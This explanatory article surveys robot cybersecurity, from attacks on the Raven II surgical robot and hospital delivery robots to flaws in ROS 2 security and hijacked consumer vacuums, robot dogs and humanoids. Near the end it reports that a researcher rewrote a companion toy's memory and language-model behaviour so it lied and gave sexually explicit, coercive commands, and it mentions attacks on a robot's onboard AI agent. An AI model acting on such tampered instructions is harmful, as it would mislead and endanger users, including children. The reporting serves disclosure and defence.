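It is uncertain how far these results apply to operations today. The team had in mind surgery on battlefields and in disaster areas, where the last part of the connection might be a wireless link to a drone or satellite. They thought most of these network problems would not arise inside a hospital. Students may also behave differently from surgeons, although earlier research found that practised users from both groups do about equally well on simple tasks with such robots.

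The main repair is to encrypt the data. This took about 3 MB of extra memory and caused no noticeable rise in processor use, though the team measured this on a separate computer placed between the console and the robot. Encrypting all the video might slow it down too much, so they recommended that the robot at least authenticate every message. Neither encryption nor authentication would stop an attacker from jamming the connection. The paper does not report whether Applied Dexterity, which sells the Raven II, made these changes.

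### Ransomware and hospital deliveries

An attacker who wants money may not need precise control of a robot. In 2019, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built Akerbeltz, prototype ransomware for Universal Robots' arms, as a demonstration. Ransomware locks a machine or its data until the owner pays. Akerbeltz completely locked the arms and their data, according to *Robot Cybersecurity, a review*.

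Alias Robotics, the company behind this research, also reported many flaws to Universal Robots that year. In *Week of Universal Robots bugs exposing insecurity*, it accused the maker of "knowingly ignoring cyber security" and of never reacting to IOActive's reports. Alias Robotics sells security for robots, so it had a commercial reason to complain, but the 2018 advisory, which offered no software fix, is consistent with the complaint.

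A locked factory arm mostly costs money. Quarta and colleagues cite an executive at the robot maker FANUC, who said an unplanned stop could cost up to $20,000 a minute. That gives criminals a motive, and it may also tempt staff to take risks to restart a line.

In a hospital, a stopped robot can delay treatment. The TUG, from the American company Aethon, is a wheeled robot that carries medicines, meals and laundry, and uses lifts and automatic doors on its own. In April 2022 Cynerio, a hospital cybersecurity company, disclosed five flaws, which it named JekyllBot:5, in the system that manages these robots. The most serious allowed anyone who could connect to the hospital's TUG server to control the robots without a password.

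Cynerio warned that an attacker could delay deliveries of medicine, block lifts, watch patients through the robots' cameras or drive the robots into people. It inferred these risks from the access that the flaws gave, and did not report any such attack on a hospital. Aethon had released fixes by the time of the announcement. The case is closer to everyday practice than the Raven II experiments, because the TUG was a commercial product that hospitals were already using.

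### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides what a message contains, but an eavesdropper can still see when messages pass and how large they are. Dodds reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada used these patterns to identify a Kinova Gen3 robot arm's actions with 97% accuracy from encrypted traffic alone. Cheng Tang, the study's lead author, compares this to watching a conversation without understanding it but still seeing who is talking and when.

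The researchers worry mainly about trade secrets and patients' privacy. An attacker who wanted to injure someone might use the same information to tell when the arm was at a dangerous point in its work, but would still need to exploit another flaw to move it.

Olesen accepts that the study raises valid concerns but considers the risk to factories low. The researchers had a short list of possible movements and an identical robot to train their system on, whereas a real production cell runs many overlapping steps with changing parts. The attacker must also already be able to eavesdrop on the connection, and anyone that far into a factory's network could do more valuable things. These objections are good for an arm on a closed network but weaker for a robot controlled from another building or country, because its traffic may pass through equipment run by third parties.

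The Waterloo team suggests changing the timing of the messages so the patterns are harder to recognise. Olesen replies that this can add delay, and that a robot's safety functions depend on predictable timing.

### Has a hacked robot killed anyone?

*Security Vulnerabilities and Threats in Robotic Systems*, a 2023 review by Abed, Al-Doori and colleagues, claims that somebody hacked a healthcare robot in 2022, that the robot then gave several patients the wrong medication, and that people died. If true, this would be the most important event in the field.

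No primary evidence is known to support the claim. It appears only in the review's abstract, without a source or the name of a hospital, country or robot. The review doesn't mention the incident again, even in its section on healthcare robots. Its tables of recent attacks include only one healthcare entry, from 2020, which cites a book chapter on the security of connected medical devices. The introduction says that attacks on robots have killed people, but the article cited for this was published in 2021, a year before the supposed deaths.

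Several deaths from a hacked medical robot would almost certainly have led to an investigation, a regulator's warning and wide news coverage. The claim may be a garbled account of the TUG flaws, which became public in the same year and involved a robot that delivers medicines, but nothing in the review confirms this. The claim is not reliable enough to repeat as fact unless Abed and colleagues or somebody else can produce a source.

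Yair Attar, co-founder of the industrial security company OTORIO, told Communications of the ACM that there had been several attacks on cobots, but that the details were often not made public. This claim is more plausible, since manufacturers are frequent targets of cybercrime and have reasons to keep quiet about it. But Attar gave no date, place or type of robot, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers moved a robot arm or only infected a computer connected to one.

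## Why is the software inside a robot hard to secure?

The Raven II surgical robot and the older Universal Robots arms acted on commands without checking who had sent them. ROS, the most widely used robot software, had the same weakness, which its designers deliberately accepted. Its successor, ROS 2, can check every message, but the robot's developers must switch the checks on, and setting them up takes a lot of work.

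### How ROS works

Willow Garage, an American robotics company, introduced the Robot Operating System (ROS) in 2007. Despite its name, ROS runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Developers use it to build a robot's software from many small programs, called nodes. A node publishes messages under a named topic, and any node that needs them subscribes to that topic.

On a simple wheeled robot, a camera node might publish pictures under "images". A planner node subscribes to "images", computes where the robot should go and publishes the result under "wheel speeds". A motor node subscribes to "wheel speeds" and turns the wheels. This design makes robots easy to modify, because a lab can replace the camera node without changing the planner.

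In the first version, ROS 1, a central program called the master keeps a list of which nodes publish which data. A new node gets a publisher's address from the master and then connects to the publisher directly. The master accepts every node that contacts it, so anyone on the network can publish wheel speeds, and the motor node will treat them as if they came from the planner.

*Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) explains that the designers of ROS left security out because they did not clearly understand the threats and were not security experts. Owners had to protect the network instead. Every PR2, an early research robot, came with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that admits only approved computers. Other developers later wrote security add-ons for ROS 1, but by 2022 nobody was maintaining the early ones, according to *SROS2*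 (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022).

### Robots on the open internet

Between December 2017 and January 2018, DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University scanned the internet three times for ROS masters that anyone could reach. Each scan covered about 3.7 billion addresses. They found 144, 122 and 102 ROS systems, of which 19, 13 and 12 looked like real robots. Many of the others were simulations, lone sensors or idle systems. Over 70% of the systems were at universities or research institutions. The systems included drones, robot arms and a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot.

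These counts are approximate because the team mostly read topic names and did not open camera feeds or move anything without permission. The scans probably also missed some robots, since many were online for only hours or days at a time, and only 41 systems appeared in all three scans.

One of the exposed robots was Herb2, a mobile robot with arms at the University of Washington. With the lab's consent, the team watched through its camera, made it speak and moved its neck. They could not work out the format of the neck command, so the lab gave them the file that described it. The lab also told them that certain neck positions could have damaged the robot.

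The team also found one of their own robots, a two-armed Baxter. They had opened a connection to it for a research project and forgotten to close it, leaving the robot exposed for several months. From outside, they could send it joint positions and change the settings that control its arms, which could have made an arm swing unexpectedly. Even a group that studies robot security can make this mistake, so protecting the network is a weak substitute for checks inside the robot.

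The team found no evidence that criminals were looking for these robots. They ran a server to record anyone else scanning for ROS, and it recorded only their own scan, but one server could easily have missed other scans.

### What ROS 2 changed

Open Robotics, the organisation that maintains ROS, proposed ROS 2 in 2014. ROS 2 has no master, and its nodes find one another through DDS, a messaging standard developed for fields such as aerospace and defence. By default, DDS lets any program join and sends messages unencrypted. A ROS 2 robot with default settings is therefore about as open to an intruder on its network as a ROS 1 robot.

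The improvement is that DDS has optional security features, and a set of tools called SROS2 helps developers use them. The process works like this:

1. The robot's owner creates two certificate authorities, which are trusted signing keys. One signs identities and the other signs permissions.
2. Each node receives a secret private key and an identity certificate. The certificate links the node's name to a public key that matches the private one.
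3. The owner lists the topics that each node may publish or subscribe to, and signs the list. Another signed file sets rules for the whole system, such as refusing any node without a certificate.
4. When two nodes meet, each checks the other's certificate and sends a challenge that only the holder of the matching private key can answer. DDS also checks their permissions.
5. The nodes agree on shared secret keys. They use these to encrypt their messages and to attach a code that reveals any alteration.

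Nodes can share a certificate and permissions, in which case they belong to the same "enclave". If the camera, planner and motor nodes each have their own, these checks stop most forged messages:

| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A stranger's laptop publishes "wheel speeds" | Authentication: the laptop has no certificate from the owner |
| The laptop presents a copy of the planner's certificate | The challenge: the laptop lacks the planner's private key |
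| A hacked camera node publishes "wheel speeds" | Access control: the camera may publish only "images" |
| The hacked camera node adds "wheel speeds" to its own permissions | The owner's signature no longer matches the file |
| An eavesdropper changes a speed in a message from the planner | The code attached to the message no longer matches |
| A hacked planner publishes a dangerous speed | Nothing: the planner may publish speeds |
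| Someone holds a misleading picture in front of the camera | Nothing: the message really does come from the camera |

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) generalises the point in the last row, noting that SROS2 protects messages once they enter the communication system but cannot verify that the data match the robot's physical surroundings.

Lauser and colleagues found a replay weakness in the DDS standard with security switched on. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), which describes the system's design, therefore looks too optimistic when it says that encryption prevents outsiders from replaying old data.

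The protection against a hacked camera node also depends on which nodes developers run in the same process. ROS 2 allows several nodes to share a process, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that these nodes then share an enclave. If the camera and planner nodes run together, an attacker who controls the camera node can also publish "wheel speeds".

### Flaws in SROS2

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, looked for ways around these checks. They built a simplified mathematical model of how ROS 2 nodes communicate, wrote down the security rules it should satisfy, and had a program search for situations that broke them. They assumed that an attacker already controlled one robot in a fleet, with valid certificates. The search led them to four flaws:

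- **Old permissions still worked.** When the owner issued a new permissions file, SROS2 did not cancel the old one. A hacked robot could keep using the old file, because its signature was still valid.
- **Robots could refuse an update.** New permissions took effect only when a node restarted its service, so a hacked robot could keep its old access by not restarting.
- **The default settings leaked information.** They did not hide which nodes were communicating, so an eavesdropper could work out how the fleet was organised.
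- **Permissions files contained too much.** Example files in official ROS 2 projects described other nodes' access as well. Developers who copied the examples would give the same information to every robot.

The team tested the first three in simulations. In an airport, a hacked cleaning robot still had access to doors in areas where it no longer worked, and closed them on other robots. On a campus, a hacked robot reported a false position for a delivery robot, so the central controller planned a route from the wrong starting point and the delivery robot crashed into obstacles. In a clinic, the attacker tracked the other robots' locations and inferred what each was doing, such as patrolling between the nurses' rooms.

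When the attacks were repeated with three small TurtleBot 3 robots, false positions made a robot crash into walls and other robots if its obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, the robot stopped because the controller's commands conflicted with what the robot's sensors detected. This local safety function prevented the collision, but the attacker could still halt the work.

Open Robotics acknowledged the findings and updated its development version of ROS 2 with instructions for manually cancelling old certificates. No complete, automatic fix existed when the paper came out. Developers had written patches for the information leak, but the main version of ROS 2 did not yet include them. Owners can fix the fourth flaw themselves by removing unnecessary entries from the permissions files.

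Permissions are hard to withdraw because the robot stores its own files and runs its own nodes. Deng and colleagues argue that network connections are too unreliable for owners to fully fix the first two flaws by checking on every robot. They propose encrypting each message separately for the nodes that are currently allowed to read it. The receiving nodes also check the sender against an up-to-date list from the owner. In tests on the TurtleBots, this stopped the three attacks.

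The flaws matter most where several organisations share a fleet, or where one robot is easier to break into than the rest. An outsider without a valid certificate could not have exploited the first two flaws.

SROS2 also depends on software outside its control. The forum post *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware* reports serious flaws in Fast DDS, an implementation of the DDS standard. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a demonstration of a supply-chain attack in which an altered copy of the SROS2 tools secretly sent out keys as it created them. An attacker with those keys could pass the identity check as a genuine node.

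### The cost in delay and effort

Early tests showed that security could slow messages down, which gave developers a reason to leave it off. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some tests on a wired network, and that larger messages took longer to encrypt. A VPN was usually faster, but it lets a whole computer onto the network, so it wouldn't stop a hacked camera node on that computer from publishing wheel speeds.

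Later results look better. In *Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023), security raised the average delay from 72.11 to 77.35 milliseconds, or about 7%. The amount of data sent per second fell by about 1%, and processor use hardly changed. The two studies used different equipment, so the better results don't prove that SROS2 itself became faster.

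The defence from Deng and colleagues has more overhead, adding about 4 milliseconds per message and raising processor use in a navigation task from 42.5% to 62.9%. They consider the delay negligible for robots that wait much longer for instructions from the cloud. It would matter more for messages to a robot's joint controllers, where 4 milliseconds could take up much of the control cycle or exceed it.

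For many teams, the bigger problem is probably the work of setting permissions. Suppose a robot has 50 nodes and 100 topics. Each node could be allowed to publish or subscribe to each topic, so there are 50 × 100 × 2 = 10,000 possible permissions. The robot needs only a small share of these. If developers leave out a necessary one, something stops working, and if they allow too many, a hacked node can do more damage.

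SROS2 can draft the list of permissions by observing a running robot. Its developers, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, admit that this captures only a snapshot and can easily miss brief requests between nodes. Robot developers then have to run the robot with the draft permissions, see what SROS2 blocks, correct the list and repeat. In 2022, SROS2 also had no special support for delivering keys to robots, and renewing certificates remained a problem. Robots that join and leave a fleet make all of this harder, because fixed permissions may no longer fit.

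Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of the ROS community in which 73% of participants thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26% had invested at all. The researchers partly blame tools that are hard to use. Several of them developed easier tools or worked for security companies, so they had an interest in this explanation, but other research supports it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites Yang and colleagues, who found that the burden of configuration and certificates often leads teams to give up on ROS 2 security entirely.

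### Would replacing DDS help?

DDS is still the default in ROS 2, but developers can now choose Zenoh, a newer middleware designed for unreliable networks such as Wi-Fi. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zenoh has had the highest level of official support since the Kilted Kaiju release in 2025. One of the paper's four authors works on Zenoh.

Developers still have to set up security if they change the middleware. *zenoh_security_tools*, listed on ROS Index and first released in April 2025, converts SROS2 certificates and permissions into settings for Zenoh, but developers must still create the keys, draft the permissions and start each node with the right settings. Deng and colleagues also argue that the flaws they found in SROS2 come from how it manages permissions, so another protocol would not by itself fix them.

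*Automotive Middleware Performance* (2025), a comparison for use in cars, measured similar delays for Zenoh and Fast DDS in most tests, but Zenoh used about 374 MB more memory. That could matter on a small robot with limited memory.

### What an open channel allowed on a robot dog

A flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, disclosed in February 2026, left one of its message channels unprotected. The Go2 uses DDS, and one of its DDS channels, or topics, carried programs that users had written for the robot. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says the robot did not check who sent messages on this topic or whether they were allowed to. An attacker on the same network could therefore send the robot a program, which would later run with full control of its computer and survive a restart.

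How much control an attacker gains depends on what the receiving node does with a message. A forged message under "images" might mislead the planner, and one under "wheel speeds" could move the robot. On the Go2, the open topic accepted whole programs, so the flaw allowed remote code execution. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and rates its severity 8.5 out of 10.

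Laflamme and a fellow researcher found the first flaw in October 2025, two days after their robot arrived. The attack failed on a newer version of the software, where Unitree had hidden the topic, but that same day they found the route through the phone app. The NVD lists this second flaw as *CVE-2026-27510* and attributes it to missing checks on the programs themselves.

SROS2-style authentication could have stopped the first attack, because a stranger's computer would have had no certificate. It would probably not have stopped the second, because the harmful program came from the user's own app. The robot would also have needed to check the program or run it without access to the rest of its computer.

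Unitree told the researchers that version 1.1.13, released in February 2026, contains fixes. The first flaw will probably remain in the EDU version, for education and research, because its users, like the early users of ROS, may want a robot that easily accepts their own programs. They will have to protect the robot's network themselves.

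## What has happened to home robots, robot dogs and humanoids?

Only one of the twelve cases below involves documented malicious use. In that case, strangers took over robot vacuums in American homes in 2024 and used them to abuse the owners. In another, an owner discovered a flaw by accident. The other ten are flaws that somebody looked for and reported.

| Date | Robots | How the flaw came to light | Repair |
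|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ecovacs vacuums | Strangers harassed owners | Maker promised an update |
| August 2024 | Ecovacs home robots | Conference demonstration | Unclear |
| September 2025 | Unitree robot dogs and humanoids | Researchers' report | Maker said it had fixed most problems |
| October 2025 | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Researchers' report | None reported |
| December 2025 | Unitree robots | Conference demonstration | Unclear |
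| February 2026 | DJI Romo vacuums | Accidental discovery | Fixed within weeks |
| March 2026 | A lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner | AI-assisted study | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Shark vacuums | Researcher's report | Fixed |
| July 2026 | Vision 60, three more flaws | Researchers' report | None reported |
| August 2026 | Unitree G1 EDU | Researcher's report | Cloud fixed, robot software reportedly fixed |
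| October 2026 | Energize Lab's Eiliko toys | Researcher working with journalists | Unclear |
| October 2026 | Unitree Go2 | Entry in a vulnerability database | Unclear |

### Vacuums that shouted at their owners

In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities. A man in Minnesota told Australia's ABC News, which reported the attacks that October, that he had seen in the app that someone else was using his vacuum's camera and remote control. After he changed the password and restarted the machine, the attacker shouted racist abuse through it in front of his family. In Los Angeles, an attacker used a vacuum to chase its owner's dog. In El Paso, an attacker shouted slurs through another vacuum until its owner unplugged it.

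The reports mention no injuries, but the attackers frightened people and could see into their homes. Denning and colleagues had warned in 2009 that a stranger's voice coming from a household robot could cause distress.

Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try email addresses and passwords leaked from other websites. This works on people who reuse passwords. The camera also required a four-digit PIN, but researchers had already shown that only the phone app checked it, not Ecovacs' servers, so someone who avoided the normal app could skip it. It is not certain that the harassers did this. Ecovacs promised owners a security update for November 2024.

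Recalling the Ecovacs case, Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) points out that the same access that lets an attacker shout through a robot also lets them spy. In August 2024, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke demonstrated another way to spy at the DEF CON hacker conference. According to *Cybersecurity AI*, they hijacked Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth and switched on the cameras and microphones. The harassers probably didn't use this method, since they were apparently working over the internet.

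### Unitree's shared software and shared key

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that starts within Bluetooth range and takes over Unitree's robots. It relied on command injection, a common flaw in which a program inserts outside text into a command and the computer runs part of that text as instructions. On these robots, the text came from the messages that set up the Wi-Fi connection.

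The flaw affected two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) reports that Unitree's models all use software derived from the same code. They also shared an encryption key, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could use it on the others.

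Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. He added in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which is of little use to an ordinary owner. Unitree said soon after the disclosure that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

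Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre also examined how the G1 behaves when it hasn't been hacked. Their 2025 paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (the later study of consumer robots has the same main title), calls the humanoid a "covert surveillance node". They found that it sent sensor readings and information about its own condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. Help Net Security reports that the data went to China.

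The robot was working as its manufacturer had built it, so this is a different problem from a break-in. The traffic shows that data left the robot, but not what Unitree or anyone else did with it. A hospital or laboratory might still object, because people near the robot had no chance to refuse. Alias Robotics benefits commercially from such findings, but others can check the traffic.

At a Chaos Computer Club congress in December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented more attacks on Unitree's robots, through Bluetooth, a long-range radio link, the live video connection and the cloud. They also attacked the robots' onboard AI agent. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) described how the video maker Benn Jordan used the Wi-Fi password to run commands on a Unitree robot dog. This looks like the weakness that Makris and Finisterre had reported eight months earlier,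 so the table does not list it separately.

### The Vision 60 still has no reported fix

INCIBE has published two advisories about the Vision 60 robot dog, each covering three flaws.

The first notice, from October 2025, includes the most serious flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The robot did not check that its commands came from the operator's own tablet, so an outsider could pose as the operator and take full control. The robot's physical ports also accepted any device plugged into them, and its app contained login details for the robot. INCIBE warns that an attacker who used those details could damage the robot or its surroundings.

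The second advisory, from July 2026, covers three flaws in a version of the operator's app. One is the missing login check that exposes the robot's emergency stop, steering and cameras. Another lets someone with an altered app join a live session, watch the video and partly control the robot without the operator noticing. The third lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. The operator would then know that something was wrong but might be unable to stop the robot from the tablet.

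Both INCIBE advisories state that nobody has reported a solution. Modern Robotics & A.I. checked the July advisory on December 4, 2026, and found no change. INCIBE's record for the missing login check has a link labelled "patch", but it leads to the advisory, not to an update. Ghost Robotics may have repaired the robots without telling INCIBE, since military customers don't usually discuss their equipment in public. For the same reason, the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened.

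### One credential, thousands of robots

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to extract the security token that proved he owned it. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026).

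Azdoufal could access the vacuums' live cameras, sound and floor plans, though he had not set out to break into anyone else's machine. DJI fixed the flaw within weeks and later paid him $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

The Shark flaw, which a researcher known as tokay0 published in July, was similar. Malwarebytes compares the cloud service to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum. Shark's rules let any vacuum with a valid certificate put commands in the others' inboxes.

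Both cloud services checked that a user or device was genuine, but not that it was allowed to control the particular robot. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. Unitree's cloud had the same flaw and released a G1's secret key to people who did not own the robot.

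The mistake is easy to miss in testing because a developer who logs in and starts their own vacuum sees the same result whether or not the ownership check exists. It appears only when someone tries to control somebody else's robot. Shuttleworth advises testers to confirm that every device has its own identity and that each identity can reach only its own data and functions.

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose a fleet has 1.5 million vacuums, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking its certificate in a given year (the chance is invented). About 15 certificates leak. If each works only for its own vacuum, 15 vacuums are exposed. If each works for the whole fleet, a single leak exposes all of them, and the chance of getting through the year without one is

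(1 − 1/100,000)^1,500,000 ≈ 1 in 3 million.

Even this is optimistic, because an attacker can buy a vacuum and extract its certificate, as tokay0 did, without waiting for a leak.

It is hard to estimate how many vacuums the Shark flaw affected, according to tokay0, who took control only of vacuums bought for the research. Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud. Of these vacuums, 673,816 (44%) gave a reply suggesting that they supported the command feature. A certificate from one region would not have worked in another.

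SharkNinja took much longer than DJI to act. By tokay0's account, the company received the report on March 1, 2026, was still reviewing it in late April, and missed its own target of July 10. The researcher published the method in mid-July, before a fix was available. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on July 20, 141 days after the report but only about a week after publication.

Publishing a hacking method before the flaw is fixed is risky because criminals can read it too, but owners could not protect themselves from a flaw they didn't know about. While the flaw was still unfixed, Malwarebytes advised owners to turn off remote control or disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

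### A humanoid that could infect another

Laflamme spent about three months on the Unitree G1 before publishing the Bluetooth takeover in August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. The attack relied on the unchecked setup messages, the key from Unitree's cloud, and a programming error that let an outsider overwrite part of the robot's memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the G1 EDU's firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

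Laflamme wrote that an attacker with this access could spy on people, tamper with the robot's AI models or disable its collision detection. Disabling collision detection would be serious because he puts the robot's weight at about 90 pounds (41 kg). Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes his warning about it running into a child. These are predictions based on the access he gained, and nobody was hurt in the research.

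The word "wormable" received the most attention. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help, "and so on indefinitely" (Novel Bits, *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots*, 2026). Makris and Finisterre had also described their 2025 attack as wormable.

In Laflamme's test, the attack spread from one robot to another in the same room. Whether it would keep spreading depends on how many vulnerable robots each hacked one meets and how often the attack works. If each hacked robot meets three vulnerable ones and the attack works half the time (again, the numbers are invented), each infects 1.5 others on average, and the outbreak grows until few robots are left to infect. If each meets only one, the average is 0.5 and the outbreak soon dies out.

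Both numbers are unknown for the G1. A warehouse or laboratory with dozens of these robots could be at risk, but a single G1 in a lobby would have no other robot nearby to infect. Robots that move between sites could carry the attack farther than Bluetooth reaches.

Unitree's fix to its cloud service also disrupts the attack's spread from robot to robot, because the attack needed a key from the cloud for each new robot. According to The Hacker News, an attacker must now have an account linked to the target robot or already hold its key. This protects many robots whose owners never install an update, but not those whose keys an attacker obtained earlier. Firmware version 1.5.5.0, released on September 1, reportedly blocks the attack on the robot itself.

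Unitree seems to handle vulnerability reports better than it used to. In 2025, Makris and Mayoral-Vilches complained that it did not respond enough to researchers. Laflamme praised its response and received $5,000 for reporting the two G1 flaws.

But its software still has serious flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), published on October 24, describes another command injection flaw in the Go2 robot dog and gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. There were no known attacks at the time. The affected versions, 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, are older than the one Unitree released in February to fix the Go2's open message channel.

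### A toy that changed its story

Azdoufal had discovered the DJI flaw by accident, but he was looking for flaws when he examined Eiliko, a talking companion robot from Energize Lab. The Verge investigated the case with him. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet.

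The service had also used the conversations to build profiles of its users, including more than 31,000 children. The profiles covered names, birthdays, relationships and personality traits. The service profiled one 52-year-old woman as feeling isolated and having difficulty trusting her family, information a scammer could easily exploit. Photographs of children and short sound recordings were available at public web addresses.

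To test whether new conversations were exposed, a reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. When the reporter asked whether the toy shared what it heard, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal obtained the full transcript within minutes.

Azdoufal then changed the toy's memory and how its language model responded. The toy called the reporter by the wrong name, described a car crash that had supposedly killed both parents, and insisted that the world is flat, even when told that a teacher disagreed.

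Some of the toy's safeguards still worked. It warned against getting into a stranger's car, and when asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. But after Azdoufal made another change, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

The reporter knew about the experiment, but a child might believe what the toy said. An attacker could do harm this way without moving a motor. Azdoufal said someone could make such changes to every Eiliko at once, but he demonstrated them on only one.

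TechSpot does not explain the technical cause, so this may or may not be another missing ownership check. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure, so it is also unclear whether the company has fixed it. No criminal use is known, but an outsider could read the private conversations of thousands of families.

### Looking for flaws with AI

The AI coding assistant that Azdoufal used on his vacuum is one sign that finding such flaws now takes less specialist knowledge. The March 2026 study in *Cybersecurity AI* tested this more directly. Its team used an AI tool called CAI to examine three consumer robots, and reported 38 flaws after about seven hours of analysis:

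| Robot | Flaws | Most worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Access to 267 connected robots |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Motor commands open to anyone in Bluetooth range |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Suction and movement open to anyone in Bluetooth range |

The Hookii mower had a variation of the fleet-wide fault. All Hookii mowers used the same login for the company's message service, so someone who extracted it from one mower could send commands to all the others. The mower also sent its location every 30 seconds without encryption and stored a detailed 3D map of its owner's property.

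The other two robots raise more obvious safety concerns. The exoskeleton is strapped to a person's legs, and the window cleaner could fall on someone if it lost suction. The team sent movement commands to the window cleaner but did not report making it fall. They suspected that an error in the exoskeleton's code could reverse its motor settings, but did not confirm this on the device.

*Cybersecurity AI* says the tool found the flaws "autonomously", which is somewhat misleading because a human operator guided the work and intervened for safety when tests reached the makers' cloud systems. Three of the 38 flaws are unconfirmed, including one that appeared once and could not be reproduced.

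The time savings are uncertain too. The team estimated that specialists would have needed 33 hours for all three robots, nearly five times as long, but it did not measure the times under controlled conditions. In the one real comparison, a human-led outside team examined the exoskeleton and found similar problems in about five hours.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, and another comes from IOActive. Alias Robotics sells a security product for robots, and the paper argues that such products should use AI to keep up with attackers. The researchers therefore have an interest in showing that AI makes robots easier to hack. Their main conclusion is still plausible, because many of the flaws were basic, such as a missing login, and finding those takes more patience than skill. Manufacturers could use the same tools to find such flaws before selling a robot.

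Finding flaws faster helps owners only if someone fixes them. The team tried to contact all three makers before publication. Hypershell replied that it was not accepting outside security research. The team decided not to request CVE numbers, arguing that the CVE system does little to get products fixed, so anyone who searches only the CVE catalogue will miss these 38 flaws.

### Why so few attacks are known

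The harassment of Ecovacs owners became public because the attackers wanted their victims to notice them. Someone who only watched through the camera would have had good reason to stay quiet. The owner might never find out, and the maker might be the only one with records of who connected, so the count of one malicious case is a minimum.

If Ecovacs was right that the attackers used leaked passwords, they needed no knowledge of robotics and no new flaw to get into the accounts. Only researchers have so far carried out the more elaborate takeovers of humanoids and robot dogs, perhaps because few people own these robots and hacking one would make little money.

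The Hookii study reports one ambiguous sign of outside access. On the company's message server, the team found a connection from Slovenia that had lasted 49 days and downloaded about 725 MB of data. The team did not identify who was behind it, but it could have been an intruder, another researcher or an owner collecting data from their own mower.

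## Which protections work for the robot itself?

Ordinary security engineering would have prevented or limited most of the robot takeovers described so far. Safety limits that nobody can change over the network best protect the people near a robot, because they still work after a break-in. But they do little to protect product quality, the owner's privacy or the production schedule. Systems that detect an attack from a robot's movements have done well in some laboratory tests, but false alarms could make them hard to use.

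### Safety limits that the network cannot change

A robot's main controller has to accept new programs and settings, so an attacker who takes it over can change them. The remedy is to put the emergency stop and the limits on speed, force and position on separate hardware that has its own sensors and can cut power to the motors. ABB's IRB 140 arm has an emergency stop of this kind. Surve and colleagues call for hard limits at the control level in humanoids.

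When the check runs also matters. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) bypassed the Raven II's software checks by altering commands after the checks had run. This could make the arms jump suddenly or halt the robot in the middle of an operation. Checking each command just before it reaches the motor gives an attacker less opportunity to alter it afterwards.

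Separate hardware doesn't prevent spying, spoiled products, stopped production or unexpected movements within the limits. It also fails if an attacker can edit its settings over the network, as IOActive did with a simulated cobot. Changing the limits should therefore require someone at the machine, for example with a key. The drawback is that a technician has to visit the cell whenever new work needs different limits.

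### Network separation

Factory robots are usually on an inner network, so an outsider has to get through many other systems first. Trend Micro therefore expects network attacks on them to come from skilled, well-funded attackers with a specific target. Keeping robots on a separate network is also one of the few ways to protect old ones that no longer receive updates.

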